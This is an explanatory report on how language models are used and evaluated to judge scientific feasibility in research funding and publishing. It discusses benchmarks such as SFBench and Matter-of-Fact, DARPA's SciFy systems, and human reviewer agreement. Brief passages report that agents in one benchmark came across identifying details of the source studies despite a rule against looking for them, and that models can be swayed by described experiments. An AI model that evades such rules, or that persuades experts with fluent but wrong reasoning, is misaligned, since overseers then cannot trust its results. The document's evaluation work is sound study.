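# AI Judgements of Scientific Feasibility and Their Risks for Research Funding and Publishing

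## What a feasibility judgement is and how its quality is measured

Research funders, journals and conferences have begun to use language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) to help them judge scientific work. They can ask a model for a feasibility judgement, which is an estimate of whether anyone could achieve a proposed or claimed result. For example, a funder might receive a proposal for a new solid battery electrolyte, the material that carries lithium ions between a battery's two electrodes. The applicants expect their material to conduct ions quickly and stay stable against lithium metal. The funder asks a model whether the idea can work, and the model returns a probability of 0.7 with a page of reasons. How useful that probability is to the funder depends on exactly what it estimates and how often such estimates have turned out right.

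### What feasibility covers

A claim is feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with suitable resources could achieve what it describes using current knowledge and technology. This definition closely follows the one in *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), for which materials scientists scored claims from -2 (extremely unlikely to be feasible) to +2 (extremely likely).

Feasibility is a weaker condition than truth. If a laboratory has made an electrolyte, that electrolyte is feasible, but a laboratory can also report a feasible electrolyte that it never made. Feasibility is also separate from novelty, importance and fluent writing. A copy of last year's best electrolyte would work but add no knowledge, a new one might work but cost too much to use in any car, and a fluent proposal can describe an impossible material.

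In practice a single score often mixes all of these. Reviewers for the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science in the UK, comment on originality, research design and methods, value for money, and outputs and impact, and then give one overall grade from 1 to 6. Only the comments on design and methods come close to judging feasibility. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) observes that a proposal's score partly estimates how likely the project is to succeed and partly what success would be worth, so a grade of 4 could belong to a safe small project or to a risky large one. Models may also weigh these ingredients differently from people. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models gave more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than human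 experts did, and in which rewording alone changed AI review scores. The funder in the example would therefore do better to ask for the probability that the material reaches a stated conductivity within three years than to ask how good the proposal is.

Several kinds of limit can make the project infeasible. Physical law is the hardest limit. For example, no electrolyte will raise a cell's voltage above what the two electrode materials provide. Technology can also be a limit, as when a ceramic layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick may be possible on a coin-sized sample but not, with any existing process, at the size of a car battery. Existing evidence is a softer limit because it changes the likelihood of success without settling whether the project can work. *Electrochemical stability and lithium insertion at the Li|Li3OCl solid electrolyte interface* (2026) describes resistance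 where the solid electrolyte meets the electrodes as a leading cause of poor performance in solid-state batteries, so a proposal with data only on the bulk of the material leaves out a likely point of failure.

The definition above assumes that the team has whatever competence and resources the task needs. A funder cannot assume this, because it wants to know whether these applicants can do the work with their own skill, time and money. A model that judges general feasibility correctly may still mislead a funder about a particular team. The word "current" also matters because, as Costello and colleagues point out, a new technique can make an infeasible claim feasible, so every verdict needs a date.

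### Where the judgement enters decisions

An agency choosing which lines of research to open may want feasibility estimates before any proposal exists. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the SFBench work under a programme to automate this kind of assessment.

Once proposals arrive, the judgement is made at several points, as ESRC's procedure shows. Staff screen the applications first. According to ESRC's *Peer review process*, three expert reviewers typically consider each one, and ESRC drops those without enough support. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, put the usual cut-off at an average grade of 4.5, though some proposals below it still reach the panel. Two panel members score each surviving proposal on a ten-point scale, and the panel discusses and ranks the best. A final committee then fits the ranking to the budget.

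A model could contribute at any of these stages. Triage decides which submissions receive full review, and a wrongly rejected proposal is hard to rescue because nobody looks at it again. At later stages, the model's score would be one opinion among several, but a single opinion can still have a large effect. Jerrim and de Vries compared proposals that had three strong reviews, one of them from a reviewer nominated by the applicant, with proposals that had two strong reviews and one weak one, all from independent reviewers. Nominated reviewers are almost always positive, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of one bad review. ESRC funded 54% of the first group and 27% of the second.

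Journals have similar stages. An editor can turn a paper down without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection, and the remaining papers go to peer review. In a finished paper, the authors report that they have already done the work, so a low feasibility estimate is a reason to look for an error in the paper.

### Five ways to mark a judge

Suppose the funder tries its model on four earlier electrolyte projects whose results it knows.

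| Project | Model's probability of success | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | worked (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | worked (1) | 0.16 |
| C | 0.7 | failed (0) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.2 | failed (0) | 0.04 |

**Discrimination** is the ability to rank successes above failures. The table allows four pairings of one success with one failure. The model gave the success the higher probability in three of them and slipped only on B against C, so its discrimination is 3/4, or 0.75. Coin-tossing would give 0.5. (Researchers usually call this number the area under the curve, or AUC.)

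**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. It has to be measured over many cases, because a single failure is consistent with a 0.8 chance of success. If a model gives ten projects a 0.8 chance of working, about eight should work. If only five do, the model is overconfident, and a funder that has seen enough cases can learn to read its 0.8 as 0.5. A funder cannot correct in this way for weak discrimination, where the model fails to separate projects that will work from those that won't. In a field where half of all projects work, a model that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a funder choose between proposals.

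The **Brier score** reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, here (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175, and lower is better. Most of the penalty comes from project C, where the model was confident and wrong. The model still did better than answering 0.5 every time, which would have scored 0.25. A Brier score must be compared with the score of a constant guess because a low score can be easy to get. Where only one project in ten works, answering 0.1 every time scores 0.09, which looks excellent, but that answer contains no information about any particular project.

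Panels produce grades and orderings, with no success or failure to check, and for these **rank correlation** is the usual measure. It runs from -1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Let a panel rank five proposals 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and let the model rank the same proposals 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four proposals are one place off, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4, and Spearman's formula gives

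1 - (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² - 1)) = 0.8.

Thelwall and colleagues use only this measure, arguing that models tend to give higher scores than experts and that a funder can correct for leniency as long as the order is right. This argument holds when a funder ranks applications, but less well when the funder applies a fixed threshold. For example, a model whose grades all fell between 4.6 and 5.0 could reach the same 0.8 and still reject no applications at a cut-off of 4.5.

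**Weighted kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance would produce on a scale with a few steps, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so on a five-point scale the penalty for an error of four points is 16 times that for an error of one. Suppose an expert scores five claims -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. One model swaps the two lowest scores, giving -1, -2, 0, 1 and 2. Another swaps the highest and lowest, giving 2, -1, 0, 1 and -2. Both match the expert on three of the five claims, but the average squared gap is 0.4 for the first model and 6.4 for the second. Pairing these scores at random would give an average of 4. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed gap to the chance gap, or 0.9 for the first model and -0.6 for the second.

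Jerrim and de Vries use rules of thumb in which a kappa of up to 0.2 means slight agreement and one between 0.61 and 0.80 means substantial agreement. These labels need some care because kappa also depends on how the scores are spread, and it can give odd results when nearly all items are at one end of the scale.

### How far human reviewers agree

An AI assessor should be compared with the imperfect human reviewers funders already use. Jerrim and de Vries analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 ESRC proposals and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between reviewers of the same proposal, with kappa values below 0.2. Differences between proposals accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers of the same proposal accounted for the other 83%. They also describe a 1981 experiment in which Cole, Cole and Simpson sent 150 real US National Science Foundation applications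 to a fresh set of experts. Around a quarter of the funding decisions would have changed, compared with half if the decisions had been made by chance.

In Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the researchers found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. This does not prove that peer review is arbitrary, though other writers have cited it as proof. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were trying to separate proposals that were all good. Across a sample of 2,076 applications of every quality, they estimated the reliability of a single NIH reviewer at 0.34, meaning that differences between proposals accounted for 34%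 of the variation in scores. In their model, this figure is also the correlation between two reviewers' scores. When they kept only the better-scoring two-thirds or so of this sample, the estimate fell to zero.

Reviewers seem to agree more often on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. An assessor that is good at identifying weak proposals is therefore good at the part of the job that people also find easier.

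Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*r*), so using three reviewers raises the NIH figure from 0.34 to 0.61. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 for single reviewers, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the averages the funders used. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. Habitually harsh or lenient reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues say some disagreement is healthy, since reviewers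 who always agreed might be too alike to catch one another's oversights.

The same reviewers can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how agreement is measured. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* covers 24,897 proposals to a European Union fellowship scheme and describes agreement as high, with a median deviation between raters of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The Norwegian reviewers' scores also look close when measured this way, at 0.57 points from the average on a seven-point scale. But most proposals score within a narrow band, so gaps of that size can change their ranking.

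Discussion does not clearly solve the problem either. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that after discussion, members of mock NIH panels agreed more with each other but not with other panels. Agreement within a panel rose to about 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement between panels was about -0.05.

These figures limit what any study of AI scores can show. If each reviewer's score is a proposal's merit plus random error, and two reviewers correlate at 0.2, then scores that matched merit exactly would correlate at only √0.2, or about 0.45, with one reviewer and at about 0.65 with the average of three. A low correlation between a model and a reviewer therefore partly reflects random error in the reviewer's score. Averaging reduces this error, which makes an average easier to match than a single reviewer's score. Comparing a model's correlation with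 averaged scores to the correlation between two single reviewers (0.24 in the recent UK data of Thelwall and colleagues) therefore makes the model look better than it is.

Scores also vary systematically, not only through random error. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned each of 142 evaluators 15 of the 150 proposals. Neither side knew the other's identity. Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own field, and the most distant evaluators gave scores about one point out of ten higher than the nearest. Because the assignment was random, distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults. They calculated that using only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals by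 more than 30 places in the ranking, on average.

Highly novel proposals also scored lower, while slightly novel ones scored higher. This evidence is less firm because nobody can assign novelty at random, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel projects really do have worse prospects. If the lower scores reflect a bias, adding reviewers will not remove it, and a model that learns to match the average reviewer will learn it too.

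### Choosing a reference answer

Every measure above compares the AI judgement with a reference answer, which is either an expert verdict or a measured result. Erosheva et al. and Thelwall et al. both conclude that no accepted gold standard exists for proposals.

Expert verdicts are quick to obtain and cover every proposal, including unfunded ones. They also carry the noise and bias just described, and Costello and colleagues go so far as to call feasibility "an opinion, not a fact". When a model's judgement differs from the panel's, it may be wrong or may reflect something the panel missed, and the score alone does not show which.

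Later success looks more objective, but it can be measured mainly for proposals that were funded. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* could follow only the 227 successful applications out of 2,063. Scores that barely separate funded proposals from one another, as in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, might still separate them well from the rejected ones. Another limitation is that citations and publications measure attention and output, and a project can produce plenty of both without achieving what it proposed.

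A failed project is ambiguous as well. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that was a reasonable idea when researchers proposed it but that they abandon because of unexpected side effects. The electrolyte team might fail because a furnace broke or the money ran out. Unlike a genuine success, which proves that the work was feasible, a failure proves only that one team did not manage it.

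Narrow questions can be answered with more certainty than broad ones. A laboratory can measure whether a given material reaches a stated conductivity at room temperature, without relying on a panel's opinion. No such measurement exists for whether the project deserved its funding, and Boudreau and colleagues note that a proposal's true quality is hard to establish even after the research is done.

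The missing results also make false rejections, which turn down work that would have succeeded, harder to detect than mistaken approvals. If the funder backs an electrolyte that cannot work, it will eventually see the project fail. A false rejection usually leaves no such evidence. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

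## Comparing AI feasibility scores with expert verdicts

The most direct way to test a model's feasibility judgement is to compare it with experts' judgements of the same claim. DARPA's Scientific Feasibility (SciFy) programme, which is behind SFBench, takes this approach. It pays several teams to build automated assessors (language models, or systems that use them, that score a claim, proposal or paper) and another team to test these assessors against specialists.

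### How SciFy systems assess a claim

DARPA's call for proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), warns that language models can produce false but convincing science very quickly, and that a rival country can make false claims about its military technology. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives an example of the second risk. In late 2022, Chinese researchers claimed that the fairly basic quantum computers of the day could in theory break the encryption that protects private messages. Some experts doubted this, but the US could hardly ignore it because it would have been disastrous if true. Clayton Kerce, who leads work on one of the SciFy systems, says the same kind of feasibility analysis could help an agency decide which unusual ideas to fund.

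DARPA planned SciFy as a 32-month program covering materials science, then AI, then quantum computing, with a test at the end of each stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies* (2024) reported contracts worth nearly $12.6 million for Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts company STR. A team led by Frank Ferraro at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, received another $3.8 million, according to UMBC News' *UMBC team leads research into AI tools that can assess the feasibility*. In the first test, the teams had 48 hours to assess more than 200 materials claims, and the testers compared the systems' scores and reasons with those of human specialists. DARPA planned to repeat this comparison for AI and quantum computing. In May 2026 it was evaluating the results on AI claims and had not yet run the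 quantum test.

DARPA asked for systems that split a claim into parts and check each part. Scientific American gives the example of self-repairing armour, which would have to stay solid in tropical jungle as well as on polar tundra. If a simulation shows that the material melts on a hot day, the claim fails. A real claim from the first test was that additives containing fluorine let lithium-ion batteries charge and discharge at up to 10 volts. A system might check whether any pair of electrodes works at 10 volts, whether the liquid between them withstands that voltage, and whether it still does after hundreds of cycles. Ordinary lithium-ion cells stay near 4 volts, so the claim looks doubtful from the first check.

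Splitting a claim into parts works better for rejecting it than for confirming it, because the claim fails if any necessary part is impossible. But a claim with five necessary parts, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, has only a 59% chance of holding (0.9 to the fifth power). The parts must also work together, and DARPA asks in its call that the systems check this too.

FARSCAPE, the system that Kerce's team built at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), passes the parts to as many as 16 agents. An agent is a language model that can take a series of steps with tools, such as searching the literature or running code. According to GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026), the agents work separately and at the same time. Their tasks include searching papers, testing the claim against established physics and building a formal chain of reasoning. A "Main Agent" then compares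 their findings, rechecks the evidence, tries to resolve contradictions and gives a score between "highly feasible" and "highly infeasible". It also lists its reasons, main sources and any unresolved questions. A human analyst can challenge or redirect the agents as they work.

The 16 agents do different jobs, so the system's output is not an average of 16 reviewers' opinions on one question. Agents that run on the same language model may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Using many agents does give the system breadth. Kerce says they can explore routes that no individual would, though some of what they find is irrelevant and the system has to select which pieces to use.

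SciFy could soon affect funding directly. GTRI is helping DARPA develop a tool called Tech Council in a Box, which would use the same reasoning engine to help the agency's staff screen proposals. It would list technical risks, earlier work and questions that a programme manager might ask.

### The first result, and the experts who changed their minds

All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with the materials scientists, which Scientific American says was DARPA's goal. The call for proposals set that goal at a weighted kappa of at least 0.4, rising to 0.6 for the second test and 0.8 for the third. At a kappa of 0.4, the disagreement between system and experts is 60% as large as expected by chance.

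That is well above the agreement among ESRC's reviewers, but the two figures are not really comparable. The SciFy experts judged only feasibility, on claims that ranged from almost certain to almost impossible, and agreement is easier when the items differ so much. DARPA also required the teams to beat the best existing AI methods, and a moderate kappa alone does not show that an elaborate system does better than asking a good model one careful question.

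Kerce also recalled that, after reading the AI analysis, the experts "changed their assessment 19 percent of the time." DARPA was still collating the official numbers at the time, so the figure rests on the memory of Kerce, whose own system was in the test. It is unclear whether the 19% refers to all the claims or only to those where expert and system had disagreed.

Kerce's explanation is that the systems connected facts from more papers than a person can hold in mind. This is plausible, and something similar happened in an earlier project, *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025), in which a materials scientist checked 100 claims against their source papers. The scientist's answers matched the model-generated labels on 93 claims at first, and on 99 after the scientist saw the model's labels and explanations. Nearly all of the scientist's errors came from overlooking evidence that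 was hard to find in the paper.

In that case the scientist could go back and check the paper. Nobody can check an alloy that hasn't been made, so a fluent argument might change an expert's mind even if it is wrong. A specialist with moderate doubts who reads a page of confident reasons with references may change their score by a point simply because disagreeing takes more work. People also revise their views after hearing from human colleagues, as the SFBench experts did, so the 19% figure means little until someone measures how often experts change their scores after reading a colleague's comments.

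DARPA could test fairly cheaply whether the AI analysis improved the experts' judgements or unduly swayed them. It could ask new experts who had not seen the analysis to score the claims on which the first experts changed their minds. If the new scores were closer to the revised scores than to the original ones, the analysis probably helped. DARPA could also show some experts an analysis with a deliberate mistake and count how many were misled.

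The kappa also depends on whether the experts score the claims before seeing the system's answers. Suppose the system and the experts at first give the same score to 100 of 200 claims. If the experts then switch to the system's answer on 38 others (19% of the total), the matches rise from 50% to 69%, although the system is no better than before. Agreement can therefore test the system only if the experts commit to their scores first.

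### SFBench

Costello and colleagues released 197 claims from this first round as SFBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with reference answers). Ten materials scientists wrote the claims, of which 61 are about lightweight aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about A15 superconductors, which share a particular crystal structure. The claims were new, so the answers were unlikely to be in a model's training data. Fewer than 10% of the claims began as suggestions from a language model.

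The scale runs from -2, meaning 95% confidence that the claim is infeasible, to +2, meaning 95% confidence that it is feasible. A score of -1 or +1 means moderate doubts, and 0 means no strong argument exists either way. The claims are spread roughly evenly over the five levels, which keeps kappa reliable.

One expert wrote and scored each claim, and a second scored it independently, without discussing it with the first. Their agreement at this stage, measured by kappa, was 0.56. When one score was positive and the other negative, the first expert received the second's comments, rewrote the claim and could change their score. The second expert then scored the claim again, and kappa rose to 0.74. Some of this rise must come from clearer wording, because experts had disagreed partly over phrases like "high pressure" that meant different things to them, and the project asked for exact values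 instead. But some of it probably comes from one expert persuading the other, so 0.74 probably overstates how much two specialists would agree on the final claims without exchanging comments.

For a baseline, Costello and colleagues gave the claims to three OpenAI models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) without web search, using one prompt that defined feasibility, explained the scale and included worked examples. Each newer model agreed more closely with the experts, but none agreed with them as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The test put the models at a disadvantage because its designers wanted claims that experts agreed on and models found difficult, and the experts had practised by trying claims out on a model and adjusting them. The experts, unlike the models, could also use papers, databases and simulations. Since GPT-5 dates from 2025, the baseline probably understates what a current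 model with search could do.

The models were very consistent over three runs, with a reliability of 0.91 for o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean identical scores every time. Averaging repeated runs of the same model would therefore remove very little error, while averaging the scores of several human reviewers would remove more.

One of the claims to be assessed is that scientists have made high-entropy alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum with the A15 structure, and that these superconduct at temperatures up to 5.18 K (about -268 °C). A high-entropy alloy mixes several metals, usually five or more, in broadly similar amounts. The claim looks unremarkable, since many A15 compounds superconduct and 5 K is a modest temperature. A model that only compared the claim with familiar facts might well score it +1.

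The expert's score was -2. In a conventional superconductor, electrons move in pairs held together by vibrations of the crystal. Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at this temperature, and magnetic fluctuations break the pairs apart. These three metals could make up as much as 80% of the alloy, so conventional superconductivity is very unlikely.

This argument is strong but not conclusive. Some superconductors contain a lot of iron, though they have other crystal structures and seem to pair their electrons in a different way. A model could also give -2 for a worse reason, for example because it has no record of the alloy and rates anything unfamiliar as impossible. It would then get full marks here but misjudge the next unfamiliar material that does work.

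For this reason, the project also had experts grade the systems' explanations for correctness and completeness. An explanation for rejecting a claim is complete if it gives one sufficient reason, but an explanation for accepting one has to cover every point the expert considers crucial. In the baseline test, the prompt also asked for links to sources. The models could not search and had to supply the links from memory, so a reader would need to check that each link exists and supports the point.

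Costello and colleagues report that good infeasible claims were much easier to write than good feasible ones. An expert could take a known alloy, raise the share of one element until the metal turns brittle, and propose a use that requires it to bend. Other experts readily agreed that such a claim was infeasible. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. SFBench is therefore likely to contain few claims that sound doubtful but are achievable, which are the ones a funder of ambitious research would most want an assessor to recognise.

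### Matter-of-Fact

Expert-written claims are expensive, which is why SFBench has only 197. Jansen and colleagues had earlier built a much larger set, Matter-of-Fact, more cheaply by having a language model write the claims. They sampled 500 materials papers that had appeared online since January 2022, and the model wrote matched pairs of claims from each. In each pair, one claim was true according to the paper and the other was false or infeasible. The set has 8,400 claims, half of them true, in the same four broad areas as SFBench.

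Each claim in Matter-of-Fact has the date of its source paper, and an assessor may use only evidence from before that date. For example, it has to predict a 2024 result from what researchers knew in 2023. The reference answer is what the paper reported, not an expert's opinion, so it is more objective but measures something slightly different from feasibility. A false claim contradicts one paper's findings, but another team might still achieve what it describes by another method.

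The best result was 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with 20 worked examples in the prompt. When the same model could search older papers, its overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 71%, but it accepted fewer false claims and rejected more true ones. It correctly identified 87% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones without search, and 64% and 77% with it. A funder using the model without search would let through many projects that cannot work, while one using it with search would turn away more than a third of those that can.

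The models did worse on claims with specific numbers. Claude Sonnet 3.7's best version scored 78% on qualitative claims and 63% on quantitative ones. Judging whether an additive helps a battery seems easier than judging whether it helps by 5% or 50%.

Even a mediocre assessor can save money where good ideas are rare and tests are expensive. Jansen and colleagues consider a system that generates hypotheses of which only 1% are true, so 10,000 hypotheses would include 100 true ones. OpenAI's o4-mini with literature search recognised 60% of true claims and 82% of false ones. An assessor with those rates would pass 60 true hypotheses and 1,782 false ones. A laboratory that tested only these would run about 80% fewer experiments and raise its success rate from 1% to just over 3%, but it would miss 40 of the 100 true hypotheses. This may be well worthwhile for a robotic laboratory with an endless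 supply of machine-made ideas. A funder has a harder choice, because each rejected idea belongs to an applicant who may have no other way to pursue it.

### Descriptions of experiments without their results

In practice, an assessor usually has more information than a one-sentence claim. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, tested how models judge a claim when they see some of the evidence behind it. For 615 claims from Matter-of-Fact, they extracted short summaries of up to ten experiments (what the researchers tested and measured) and up to five outcomes (what they found) from each source paper. Five models then judged whether each claim was feasible, seeing it alone or with the experiments, the outcomes or both. Some conditions left out a random half of the summaries.

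| Model | Claim only | Half the experiments | All the experiments | All the outcomes | All of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19 percentage points when given half the experiments without their outcomes, which left it no better than chance. Three other models lost 8 to 11 points. These drops are larger than the variation between runs, about 3 to 5 points, while GPT-5.1's small changes are within it. The four models that lost points did slightly better with all the experiments than with half, but still worse than with none.

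Mohammadi and colleagues think the models give too much weight to a match in topic between claim and experiment, and rarely assess whether the experiment tests the claim. Their second dataset supports this reading. Published papers support every statement in it, so the right answer is always "feasible". Supplying half the experiments raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 99%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 77% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok improved by a few points, and GPT-5.1 hardly changed. The simplest explanation of both results is that a description of relevant experiments makes most of these models more likely to answer "feasible", whether or not the claim is true.

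This is worrying for research funding because grant proposals also describe experiments that have no results yet. If a detailed plan alone makes a model more likely to approve an idea, applicants could raise their scores by adding plausible methods to an idea that cannot work.

There are several reasons not to carry the result over directly, including the wording of the prompt. In the version they print, Mohammadi and colleagues tell the models to base the decision on the evidence provided. If they used the same wording when the evidence was only a list of experiments, the models may have set aside what they had learned about the material in training and had nothing useful to base the decision on. A funder could instead tell a model to use what it learned in training.

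The summaries may also have left out too much. Given all the outcomes, the five models scored only 64% to 66%. But when Jansen and colleagues gave models the whole source paper, o4-mini judged 96% of claims correctly and Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged every claim in its smaller sample correctly. The newer models in the later study are unlikely to be worse at reading results, so the extracted outcomes probably often lacked the detail needed to judge the claim. However, Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of the extractions against the papers, and the examples they print mostly pass.

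A proposal also differs from these summaries. It may contain pages of method and some preliminary data, which count as outcomes. Its applicants designed the experiments to test their idea, whereas the experiments in Matter-of-Fact came from a paper whose findings contradicted the false claim. A test on complete research plans would be a closer match. *SoundnessBench* (2026) is a step in that direction for machine-learning research. It covers the methodological soundness of studies at the proposal stage, but not their novelty or eventual impact.

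The choice of model also matters. GPT-5.1 was steady under the same conditions that caused errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all language models share the weakness. Age alone does not explain the difference, because Grok 4.1 Fast came out in the same month as GPT-5.1 and still lost 10 points. Before relying on a model, a funder can test it by scoring old proposals with and without their methods sections. If infeasible ideas score much higher with the methods included, the model is responding to the presence of a plan rather than its quality.

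### Narrow experts and outdated limits

Agreement with experts is a limited measure of accuracy, because a system that was right where the experts were wrong would lose marks. SciFy's final target is a kappa of 0.8, which is higher than the 0.74 that the SFBench experts reached with each other after revision. A system might reach that target by matching the judgements experts share and avoiding their individual errors. Someone would have to make the material to settle the remaining disagreements, whereas tests that score predictions against measured results already have an answer to check against.

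Suitable experts are also scarce. Costello and colleagues expected a superconductor specialist to struggle with claims about alloys, but they found that experts struggled even within their own subfield, because each tended to write claims too narrow for a second expert to judge with confidence. They therefore asked for claims that another expert in the subfield could reasonably assess. This made the reference answers more dependable, but it also removed the most specialised claims, which real proposals often contain. A model with moderate knowledge of every field may judge such claims better than an expert from a neighbouring field but worse than the few people who work on the exact problem. SFBench provides little evidence about how models compare with those few people, because a claim that only one person can judge can't be checked against a second opinion.

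Reference answers also go out of date. One worked example in the SFBench prompt is the claim that a lanthanum hydride, La4H23, superconducts at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. The correct score is +2, and the supporting evidence includes papers on lanthanum hydrides from 2023 and 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2022 would have to reason from related compounds and might reasonably give a lower score. Conversely, if a new technique makes a claim achievable after experts have scored it -2, a model that has read about the technique will lose marks for answering correctly. Costello and colleagues therefore want systems to use only information from before the date of the expert verdicts.

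This is easy to enforce for a literature search and much harder for what a model has already learned. To look for signs of the problem, Jansen and colleagues compared accuracy on claims from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The difference was only about one percentage point in either direction for all three models. Their accuracy apparently did not come just from having seen the papers in training, and it did not drop noticeably on slightly newer science. That is mildly reassuring for funders, but most papers make small advances within known limits, so an average over thousands of claims could easily miss the rare case in which a new method removes a limit that the model still applies.

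GTRI deals with outdated assessments by repeating them. An extension to FARSCAPE can rerun an analysis daily, weekly or monthly, and can have a single agent re-examine only the part of a claim where the science has changed. This suits an agency watching a rival's technology over several years. A grant applicant normally gets one verdict, so a funder that rejects a proposal as infeasible would need to record the limit behind the model's verdict and reconsider the proposal if that limit is overcome.

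## Checking AI predictions against experiments

Unlike measuring a model's agreement with experts, testing its predictions against measured results can show that it is better than the experts. A correct prediction gets full credit even if every expert expected something else.

Measured results contain random error too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) repeated 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each with different random starting points. They expressed forecasting errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would have been off by at least 0.21. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between those two figures. A forecaster's error should be compared with the lowest error possible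 given the noise, just as agreement with a panel should be compared with how far panel members agree with each other.

### Keeping the answers hidden

A published result is a fair test only if it was not in the model's training data and the model cannot look it up. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of AI methods in which at least one method had appeared after its main model's knowledge cutoff, and limited literature searches to older papers. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used new experiments, so there were no published results to find. But its tasks came from old public data-science competitions, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of similar solutions.

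Keeping the answers hidden was harder in *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), because its agents could search the web for up to eight hours. The researchers removed the names of the source studies, shuffled the experiments and kept the measurements in a separate system that only the grading program could reach. The agents were instructed not to look for the original study or use remembered results, and to stop if they came across any. The search tools recorded requests but didn't block them, so this rule depended on the agents obeying it. A scan found identifying details of the source study in 110 of 1,300 runs. Those runs beat chance about as often as other runs on the same tasks (41% against 42%), so leaks probably did little to raise the scores. A further 16 tasks provide the cleanest check because they use unpublished laboratory results.

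### Ranking laboratory experiments

The 100 public tasks come from 85 papers published in Nature Portfolio journals between January 2025 and August 2026. They cover chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. A typical task describes about 16 experiments that differ in, for example, one ingredient, and the agent has to rank them by a measured result such as yield or strength. The score is the rank correlation with the measured order, so random rankings average 0. The agents could read papers, write code and run simulations, whereas earlier tests such as SciPredict mostly posed single questions and gave the model no tools.

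Tu and colleagues tested thirteen configurations, each a combination of a model, the software that runs it as an agent, and an effort setting. Mean scores, adjusted for which tasks each configuration completed, ranged from 0.227 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to 0.478 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Six configurations, all using Anthropic or OpenAI models, scored at least 0.39, and the other seven scored 0.315 or less. In the median run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, versus 50% by guessing. The agent's top-ranked experiment had the highest measured value 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 16% for random rankings.

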